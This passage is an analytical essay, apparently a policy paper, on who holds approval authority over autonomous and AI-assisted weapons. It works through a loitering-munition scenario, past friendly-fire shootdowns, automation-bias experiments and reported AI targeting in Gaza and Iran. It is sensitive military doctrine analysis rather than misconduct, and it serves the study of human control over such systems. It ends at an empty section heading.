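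As a compromise, the draft lets the dead commander's approval stand for ten minutes, during which only the division commander may widen the limits or approve a doubtful target. By 05:00 the deputy must confirm the takeover, after seeing the limits, the harm estimate, the munitions' positions and the number of attacks left. Otherwise the operator calls off every munition still in contact. Requiring the operator to abort the whole mission at once would be safe for the village, but it would let the enemy stop 24 munitions with one missile. Letting them run for the full 40 minutes would be worse, because nobody with authority would be checking the dead commander's judgement against new information.

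Ten minutes is an arbitrary figure, and the division commander would have to set the actual one beforehand. Command of a brigade can pass by radio in one sentence, but the deputy cannot judge the operation without the map and the munitions' status. The second command post must therefore have the same displays and access codes as the first. If the law required a designated commander for each attack, the record would also have to show the minute at which that commander was replaced and who held the role in between.

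A written plan would make the handover easier. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Before a mission, the commander works through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up long stretches in which little happens. The commander then signs a directive that describes the weapon, the conditions it can cope with, the missions it may carry out and the legal obligations that apply. The directive also distinguishes the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised.

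The deputy could read a summary of this at 04:55 and learn what the munitions may do. But Devitt's directive would also contain the signing commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and the deputy may be more cautious. Devitt suggests that higher commanders should understand each directive under them and accept ultimate responsibility for it, but does not discuss a successor who inherits one halfway through a mission. The simplest remedy is to require the deputy to take part in the planning.

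At 05:05 enemy jamming disrupts one munition's satellite navigation, and it drifts over the western boundary into the allied brigade's area. The order bars attacks outside the box, but the munition's software may still calculate that it is inside, so someone must track it independently. The French committee lists geographical tracking as one way for people to keep or regain control. The operator aborts the munition, and the brigade warns the allied headquarters on a channel they had agreed on beforehand.

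A 500-metre buffer inside the boundary would make this safer. At 100 kilometres an hour, a munition takes 18 seconds to cross it, giving the operator that long to notice and react. The buffer also removes 2 of the 24 square kilometres from the search.

Five minutes later a real enemy radar drives across the same boundary, with another munition following it. An artillery brigade would not normally fire into a neighbour's area without the neighbour's consent. The rule for the munition mirrors this, so the brigade commander cannot extend the box westwards alone and must ask the allied commander, or the lowest headquarters with authority over both brigades. If the allied commander's national rules forbid attacks in which no person selects the target, the ally could agree on condition that the operator selects this particular radar. The munition would then act as a semi-autonomous weapon for that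 one attack.

The allied brigade also has radars, and if both armies bought from the same supplier, the munitions may match an allied radar to one in their library. So the neighbours need to know the target class as well as the edges of the box. The US Navy planned to rely on similar shared knowledge for CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that released a torpedo at passing submarines. According to CNAS, friendly and allied submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. Avoiding a mine anchored to the seabed is easier than avoiding a drone that can drift.

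Under JSP 936, British officials must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it, and should take similar care before sharing British AI. If the allied brigade were British, neither rule would cover an American munition that flew into its area, because Britain would not be using or sharing the munition.

The Cove's imagined strike is closer to this problem. An Australian commander with 90 seconds to act on a partner's targeting model asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The draft script has the legal officer check that Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the partner built into the tool. The same check would work at the boundary if each brigade's commander applied their own nation's rules and either commander could refuse.

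### How far the existing models go

The French opinion is the closest of the four models to a set of command rules. France has renounced fully autonomous weapons, which the committee defines as weapons able to change their own rules of operation. The committee says these would "break the chain of command", but it accepts partially autonomous weapons that carry out tasks within a framework the command has set. The 24 munitions would fall into this group, so France could in principle use a weapon that the Pentagon calls autonomous.

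For every mission, the French committee wants the command to define the target, the area, the time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon must not be able to leave this framework unless the chain of command intervenes, and the chain must explicitly approve any new framework, even in an emergency. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it. An order based on this text should state that a drone operator may call off a single attack on a bus, since the committee presumably did not mean to prevent that.

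The French model does not specify which ranks hold authority. The committee notes that each operation order already sets out who is responsible for opening fire, according to the theatre, the mission and the surroundings. It expects commanders to set the degree of control over the new weapons much as they do for current ones, which is close to mirroring without a statute. But it also expects higher headquarters to want more control because the weapons are technically complex. The committee's opinion is advisory, but a French working paper for the UN talks, listed under GGE on LAWS (2021), builds on it. The paper proposes that people always define and validate the rules of engagement and a precise framework for each mission.

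JSP 936 carries more weight inside its own ministry, because much of it is compulsory. The ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary or, in exceptional cases, ministers must approve projects with critical or severe ethical risks, while the organisation running a project approves it if the risks are moderate or minor. For every agreed context of use, someone must state who is ultimately accountable and how people exercise control, and must review this if the context changes. That would force the brigade's superiors to settle much of the table of authorities before the munitions arrived.

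The British policy has the same weakness as Directive 3000.09, because its approval levels apply to projects and not to attacks. According to its cover note, many of the supporting tools are still in development and the policy is an "aiming point". Each major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. *Supporting Resources*, a guide made with the ministry's research laboratory, notes that the second part of the policy, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the ministry would rate 24 munitions hunting for radars.

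Devitt's directive would give the brigade the best single document, because it puts the limits, the reasoning and the division of responsibility in one place. Its weakness comes from the medical analogy. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that patients' directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways the directives don't cover. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not change its mind. This is fair for a radar hunt, where the munitions have only one job. But an enemy, unlike an illness, can look for gaps in the directive, and one who learns how the munitions choose targets will park radars where the limits help least.

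The Cove's procedures are the most practical and the narrowest of the four. The article proposes them because published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who act on AI recommendations, and it presents them only as examples for units to adapt. They assume that a person approves every strike, so in the radar hunt they would apply only to targets that the munitions refer to a commander. The article also calls on Australia to decide when an update to targeting software should trigger a new legal review, which would help with the manufacturer's late-night offer.

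| Model | Status | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Defence Ethics Committee | Advice to the armed forces minister | The chain of command sets, changes and cancels missions; a change to the weapon's field of employment needs a separate process | Which rank decides; how far an operator may act alone |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Ministry policy | Who approves projects; testing after updates; removal of misbehaving systems | Who approves attacks; who clears a restart in the field |
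| Devitt | An academic proposal | What a commander should study and sign before a mission | The commander's rank, the legal limits, and what happens when the plan does not fit |
| The Cove | One author's examples | How a commander might question an AI recommendation | The wording, the thresholds, the second approver's rank and the longest acceptable delay |

A department could combine these sources fairly easily. It would take the basic rule on who may change a mission from the French guidelines, the treatment of updates from JSP 936, the form of the order from Devitt's directive, and the ranks from the ordinary hierarchy. The commander would use The Cove's script when a target was doubtful.

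The department would have to write the rules on succession from scratch. JSP 936 has no procedure for passing control of airborne weapons to a new commander, and neither do The Cove's five examples or the French committee's 25 guidelines. The Cove asks its readers to try one of the draft procedures before their next exercise. A unit that did so could also have the umpires declare its headquarters destroyed while the weapons were in the air, and see whether the deputy had the authority, the information and the passwords to take over.

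## Can a commander judge at machine speed?

The brigade's 24 munitions could attack radars without human approval. Suppose the division commander instead orders the brigade commander to approve each target individually, as for an artillery strike. If each munition reports a possible target every ten minutes, 144 requests arrive in an hour. At one minute per request, reviewing them takes 144 minutes, which would occupy 2.4 officers full time.

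Even three officers would struggle, because requests come in bunches. By the standard formula for queues, if requests arrived at random and reviews varied in length but averaged one minute, about two-thirds of requests would have to wait, and the average delay across all requests would be 65 seconds. A fourth officer would cut the average delay to about 11 seconds. But a brigade has only one commander, who could keep up with at most ten munitions and would then have no time for the rest of the battle.

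The brigade could add approvers, but this would give them authority that the normal hierarchy reserves for the commander. It could also slow down, which a ship under missile attack could not do. A munition that circles for 65 seconds uses only about 1 per cent of a 90-minute mission, and the main risk is that the radar switches off or moves in the meantime.

Software could also reduce the number of requests the commander sees. At this rate 216 would arrive during the mission, but the order allows only ten attacks, so at least 206 would not lead to an attack. Many would be repeat sightings of the same radar. If the software merged those and dropped weak matches, the commander might see a dozen. The commander would never learn which matches the software had dropped, but a dropped match means no attack, so a mistake here would mean missing a radar rather than damaging a clinic.

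The remaining option is to approve a class of target in advance, as the original order did. Air-defence units have worked this way for decades.

### How air defence approves targets in advance

Weapons control status is a standing order that tells an air-defence unit how sure it must be before it fires. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay, sets out the three settings and argues that they suit autonomous weapons. Applied to the radar hunt, they would work roughly like this:

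| Status | What a crew may engage | What it would mean for the munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | They search and report, and a commander orders each attack |
| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile | They attack objects that match the library closely enough |
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | They attack any radar that they cannot identify as friendly |

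A commander sets the status to suit the threat and the surroundings, and may give different units different settings. Delegated engagement authority works alongside the status. A senior commander might let batteries fire at ballistic missiles on their own authority but keep decisions about aircraft at a higher headquarters. If a battery then switches on an automatic mode, the machine fires within limits set by higher command. Headquarters does not approve each shot, but it is clear who authorized the firing.

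The essay argues that commanders already exercise their judgement by choosing a weapons control status, not by deciding each shot, so a machine that fires within that status changes little. It would allow weapons tight or weapons free in the Taiwan Strait during a declared war, when large warships would be easy to tell from the little civilian traffic left, but would require weapons hold in central Tehran. It calls for doctrine to say this openly and to allow the most permissive settings only where targets are easy to tell apart.

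Troops already know the terms, and it would be simple to log who set each status and when. The department would still have to decide which rank may set the status to "weapons free", since "the responsible commander" could be a captain or a general.

A harder problem is deciding what "positively identified" means when no person identifies the target. For the munitions, an order of "weapons tight" is only as strict as the matching threshold an engineer chose. If the commander doesn't know that threshold, the order is much vaguer than it sounds.

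The scheme also depends on the sky being orderly. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three ways to control an autonomous weapon, which are limiting what it may do, structuring the environment in which it works, and having people supervise it. Air defence relies heavily on structuring the environment. There are few kinds of target, and friendly aircraft fly along published routes and carry transponders that answer an electronic challenge. A farmer's lorry has no such transponder and follows no published route. Weapons free on a country road would expose every lorry that nobody had identified as friendly to attack, because the settings distinguish only friends from enemies and have no separate category for civilians.

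In 1988, a US warship shot down an airliner while fighting in the Persian Gulf, where the airspace was managed but crowded. Eighteen commercial air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and one regional control centre handled at least 1,775 airline flights in a week.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis air-defence system was then fairly new to combat. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the events from the ship's data tapes.

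The captain, Will Rogers, had the authority and the duty to defend the ship, but he also consulted his superior. About three minutes before firing, the crew told the admiral commanding the regional task force that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching and that they intended to engage at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The admiral agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. They warned it repeatedly and heard no reply. At 20 miles Rogers held fire, because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he would expect from an attacker.

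The machine's data were right. The tapes show that the aircraft was inside its assigned airway, was sending a civilian transponder code and had climbed continuously since take-off. It was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it.

The crew misidentified the aircraft and then misreported its movements. Early in the flight, the operator who queried the aircraft's transponder received a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had left the equipment pointed at the airport, which military aircraft also used, so the signal may have come from another plane on the ground. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14. In the last half-minute, a sailor at another console began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although that console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts who interviewed the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which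 a person under stress expects an attack and unconsciously rejects data that don't fit.

Several people could have caught this. The captain's air-defence adviser had a display in front of him that would have shown the climb, but he passed on the report without looking. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people he worked with. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody pursued the suggestion. Rogers was watching a gun battle with Iranian small boats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time. The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the first radar contact, but the commander of US forces in the region said Rogers had less than one minute to make it.

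The admiral's approval added very little, because he thought he was approving an attack on an F-14. His staff had airline schedules in their operations office but had not plotted them in the room where they followed the battle. A second level of command is a real check only if it has its own information, and a rule about the approving officer's rank does not guarantee that.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. The regional commander thought the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive, given the aircraft's course, its silence and the fight already under way. Both thought the captain had acted reasonably on what he knew. Crowe also wanted the display changed to help the captain pick out vital facts, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. That change might have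 helped more than requiring another approval.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The error started in the Patriot system. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a formally complete chain of command. A four-star American officer ran the war, an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, and the land commander held operational command of the Army's batteries. But the battery fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed.

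The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado beginning its descent met those criteria. The battery challenged the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. British investigators concluded that the transponder had failed, probably because it lacked power, and that the Tornado's crew didn't know. A simpler back-up code might have identified the plane, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

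Commanders above the battery were poorly placed to object because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

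The crew obeyed their rules of engagement, but the British board concluded that those rules were too weak to protect friendly aircraft and listed them among the causes. Advance approval can fail even when everyone follows orders, because the conditions set in advance can be wrong. Weapons hold status might not have prevented the shot, since it still allows self-defence.

Less information is public about the second case, in which a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says the system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other, which must have been the F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. A Washington Post article reprinted in the AI Incident Database reports that a command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, so by this account the command centre's involvement did not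 prevent the shot. The military's published summary did not explain how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

The board's figures show why such errors are hard to avoid. During the 30-day campaign, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but also to roughly two in eleven of the objects in these engagements. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by this much, even a very accurate classifier will produce a worrying share of bad shots.

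The same arithmetic applies to the radar hunt. If the munitions examined 1,000 harmless objects and mistook one in 200 for a radar, they would make five false identifications, equal to the number of real radars the staff expected. The brigade commander could not work this out from a test report that gave only the error rate. The commander would also need an estimate of how many harmless objects were in the box.

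The board said the Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which is sensible outside heavy attacks.

### The same trouble in 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired at two US Navy jets approaching an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea to land. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier's group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other missed. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser launched both missiles within about a minute and also targeted a third jet without firing on it.

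TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working on the night of the shootdown. Calls to cease fire went unheard or unheeded. The ship had worked with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. The captain had the authority to fire, and the Navy's investigators judged the decision "neither responsible nor prudent". They added that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

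In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not speak up strongly enough. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Better training might help with both problems, but a sailor who does not know that the identification system is broken has little reason to speak up.

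A drafter could address that by covering sensor failures in the order. If the transponder equipment or the data link failed, the weapons would go to a stricter status until a named officer had checked the fault and reset them. On the Gettysburg this would have been a serious risk, since the ship was defending a carrier against real missiles, but someone would at least have had to tell the captain what was broken.

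None of these shootdowns happened because the wrong rank held authority, and a law that copied the ordinary hierarchy would have left each decision at roughly the same level of command. The problem can also occur without an automatic system. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down American F-15s, and a crewed Kuwaiti fighter is suspected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

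### Experiments on machine advice

Requiring a person to approve each target is only useful if that person catches the machine's mistakes. People can rely too heavily on a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject good output, which they call algorithm aversion. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites evidence that people defer to machines more under pressure, and warns that having a human in the loop can provide reassurance without any real effect on the decision.

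Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the wings and tail to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds, then ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds per aircraft and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters also varied whether the adviser had completed extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

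People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to trust it too much, while those with the most background were better at judging when to rely on it. This is relevant to an army that gives its officers a half-day course on AI before they use targeting software. But the participants were civilians surveyed in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

In May 2025 the same test went to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could see the right answer:

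| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

In rounds where the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had completed extensive testing as when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. An army would want the cadets' habit, since a commander should trust a well-tested weapon more than a new one.

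The practice scores weaken the comparison. With only two possible answers, guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so most of the public sample could barely do the task. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment helps, but it cannot fully correct for comparing them with people who could do the task.

The figures on rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say their count covers cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in any round. That would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 they counted. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change. If so, the 44 per cent is not evidence that cadets ignore good advice. The finding on wrong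 advice is more reliable, because a person had to abandon a correct answer to be counted.

The researchers also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. That overstates what Aegis could do. Admiral Crowe pointed out in the 1988 inquiry that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. Aegis did have the right altitude, but the crew believed a shouted report instead.

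### What a laboratory task leaves out

Identifying a wing shape in seven seconds is fairly close to what a drone operator does with an unclear picture, but it is much less like command. A brigade commander has to weigh the target against civilian harm and the legal adviser's doubts while dealing with several other problems. The cadets worked alone, with no staff who might mislead them and no senior officer waiting for an answer. They were in no danger, and their mistakes had no consequences.

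The cadets also had reason to expect errors, because half of the advice in the experiment was wrong. A fielded targeting system would be wrong far less often. An officer might approve 99 sound recommendations before the first false one, and the evidence suggests that people stop checking when a system is that reliable. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So the figure for a fielded system could be higher than the cadets' 8 per cent, even if their training works.

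The cadets were also not yet commanders. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The researchers describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want similar tests of sergeants and of mid-career and senior officers. Inquiries into the shootdowns examine the disasters, so they do not show how often a captain or a battery crew rightly doubted the machine.

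A better trial would put brigade commanders and their staffs in a simulator and have them run the radar hunt. Some would approve each target, and others would set the limits in advance and leave an operator to call off bad attacks. A third group would do the same job with artillery, because the HALO Act takes ordinary operations as its model, and those may also involve mistakes. The organisers would vary the number of requests from perhaps 15 to 144 an hour. They would include a clinic missing from the map, break a transponder without telling anyone, and start a second fight to distract the commander. They would count mistaken attacks and missed radars, and record whether anyone on the staff noticed the problem and said so.

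A realistic trial of this kind would take a lot of officers' time. The organisers would need about 200 wrong recommendations in each group to distinguish, by the usual statistical standards, a group that accepts 10 per cent of them from one that accepts 20 per cent. If an officer reviews 60 recommendations an hour and one in twenty is wrong, the officer sees three wrong ones an hour, so each group would need about 67 officer-hours. If only one in a hundred were wrong, each group would need more than 330 officer-hours. The true numbers would be higher, because one careless officer can make the same mistake repeatedly.

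Armies already run large command-post exercises and could plant errors in the approval requests over a year or two at modest cost. If commanders caught most of the errors at 15 requests an hour but few at 60, the rules could cap how many requests each officer handles an hour. If commanders who set limits in advance made no more wrong attacks than those who approved every target, there would be little reason to require separate approval for each target when the weapons are hunting radars, though hunting lorries near a village would need its own trial.

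## Do approval levels hold in wartime?

Exercises with planted errors could show how well officers judge under a heavy workload, but not whether an army keeps its approval levels once a war begins. Recent wars offer some evidence. In Gaza and Iran, software proposed targets faster than earlier staffs could have examined them. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Many of these attacks would probably have fallen outside the HALO Act's command rules, which seem to exempt much advisory software.

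Higher command can openly weaken a rule that reserves some strikes for a senior officer by ordering that someone more junior may approve them. The rule can also weaken without leaving an obvious trace, if the senior officer keeps the authority but spends only seconds on each decision, or if bad data makes a dangerous strike look routine, so that nobody sends it up the chain.

### Gaza

Israel's military lowered its approval level immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. It authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of military targets even if up to 20 civilians might die, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The Times, which interviewed more than 100 people, including senior military officials (JTA, *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*), found that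 the army had also relaxed other safeguards, used contested methods to estimate the risk to civilians, and attacked with less intelligence on each target than in earlier conflicts.

That order set how many deaths an officer could risk. A separate dispute concerns how people became targets. Abraham (2024) reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts +972 shared with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024).

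In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), Abraham writes that the army gave "sweeping approval" early in the war for officers to adopt Lavender's lists. The army did not require them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone, or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said people often acted only as a "rubber stamp". Before authorising a bombing, that source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male.

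The Israeli military disputes this account. In a response quoted by The Cove, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called +972's figures "baseless in fact". The Cove points out that even if the military is right, its procedure is not documented well enough to withstand independent review.

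The disputed figures matter because they determine what approval could have achieved. At 20 seconds per name, five officers could review the reported list of 37,000 names in about 41 hours each, roughly one working week. At ten minutes per name, they would need about 31 weeks. The Cove rightly argues that a force needs a written procedure whether its officers take 20 seconds or 200, but an officer with 200 seconds could at least open the file and notice that the intelligence is old.

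The check Abraham describes was also poorly chosen, because the only mistakes it would catch were women on the list. If one name in ten was wrong, which is another disputed figure, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 errors. An officer could do the check perfectly and still approve every man among them.

The software's main contribution was the number of targets it produced. With a very long list, a force can use the same permissive limit every day for months, whereas it would soon run out of targets on a short one. The software did not set the limit of 20 civilians, which officers could also have applied to targets that analysts had found by hand. According to Abraham, commanders also chose not to require a thorough check. They could have kept the long list and required ten minutes of checking for each name, but this would have meant fewer strikes.

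The contested risk estimates may have mattered as much as the limit. If 30 civilians are in a building but the estimate is 15, the strike falls within the mid-ranking officer's authority and no superior has to review it. An underestimate can therefore let a lower-ranking officer approve a strike without any change in the rules.

Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports the monitoring group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, or more than five a day from the start of the war. The count is consistent with a looser limit, but it cannot show which officer approved each strike or whether Lavender had proposed the target.

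### Scarlet Dragon and the shrinking staff

The American system, Maven, developed partly through exercises. In 2020 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began a series called Scarlet Dragon, in which it tried out AI targeting software. The corps estimated that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to Emelia Probasco, who studied the corps in 2024 for Georgetown University's research centre CSET.

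If both cells handled 1,000 targets in a day, with half their people on shift at any time, the large cell would have 24 hours of staff time for each target and the small one about 14 minutes. Much of the difference was presumably dispensable clerical work, such as copying coordinates between systems, but some of those 2,000 people would also have known things the others did not.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says ordinary planning has built-in checks and balances because it brings together many people with different expertise. AI may consider the same factors, he says, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision.

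CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends that other forces adopt some of the corps's practices, such as having operators and software engineers develop tools together. It also recommends that the Pentagon fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands. Those teams could replace some of the lost scrutiny if they told commanders how often the software was wrong, and in what circumstances.

The limited evidence on whether such software makes strikes safer is not encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced, with no evidence that the software had reduced harm. Other changes in the campaign could explain the rise, so the finding does not prove that Maven caused it.

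### The war with Iran

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 1,000 on the first day, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that with the help of AI, processes that once took hours or days now took seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said intelligence reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, which helped crews avoid Iranian threats.

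Official statements about who approved the strikes are very general. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also argues that human judgement remains central to targeting. Both may be right, but "human commanders" could mean colonels or four-star admirals. The public record does not show which ranks held engagement authority, or whether Central Command changed the approval levels when the war began.

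Planners can prepare targets long before a war, so commanders may have approved many of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in advance. The pace of the strikes therefore does not prove that officers approved them in seconds. Advance approval explains the following weeks less well, when US forces struck about 320 targets a day. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, said the military was using the software mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

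A person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it, according to a New Yorker report cited by Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The number of clicks does not show how long people thought between them. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

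### The school in Minab

The best-documented failure is the strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli campaign. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission said that a US attack with two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime.

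EconoTimes also summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and Maven included it in its recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

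The technology scholar Kevin Baker argues that the site had stopped being part of a Guard compound by 2016 at the latest, which would mean the record was about ten years out of date. He blames both the people who failed to update the database and those who built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal" (quoted in Small Wars Journal).

A wrong label in a database can mislead the officer who approves a strike and can also change which officer approves it. Approval levels often depend on the expected civilian harm and on whether a site has special protection. If the database describes a school as a military facility, the estimate of civilian harm will probably be low and no warning will appear. The request might then never reach the senior officer who has to approve attacks near schools, and the rule on approval levels would not protect the children even if everyone followed it exactly.

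It is unknown whether this happened at Minab, because none of these accounts gives the rank of the officer who approved the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The military had not officially accepted responsibility by late September.

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer the question, but it has moved slowly. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release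 date. Until it publishes the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether a general examined the site and missed the mistake or a more junior officer approved it as one entry in a long list.

Central Command has since made dozens of changes to Maven with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software. The Yeshiva World reports that the system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also now review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorises a strike.

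These changes add scrutiny before the decision and, as far as the public account shows, do not change the approval level. That is probably the right priority, since a general who consulted the same database would have seen the same false label. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so someone has to act on its warnings.

### The revised targeting doctrine

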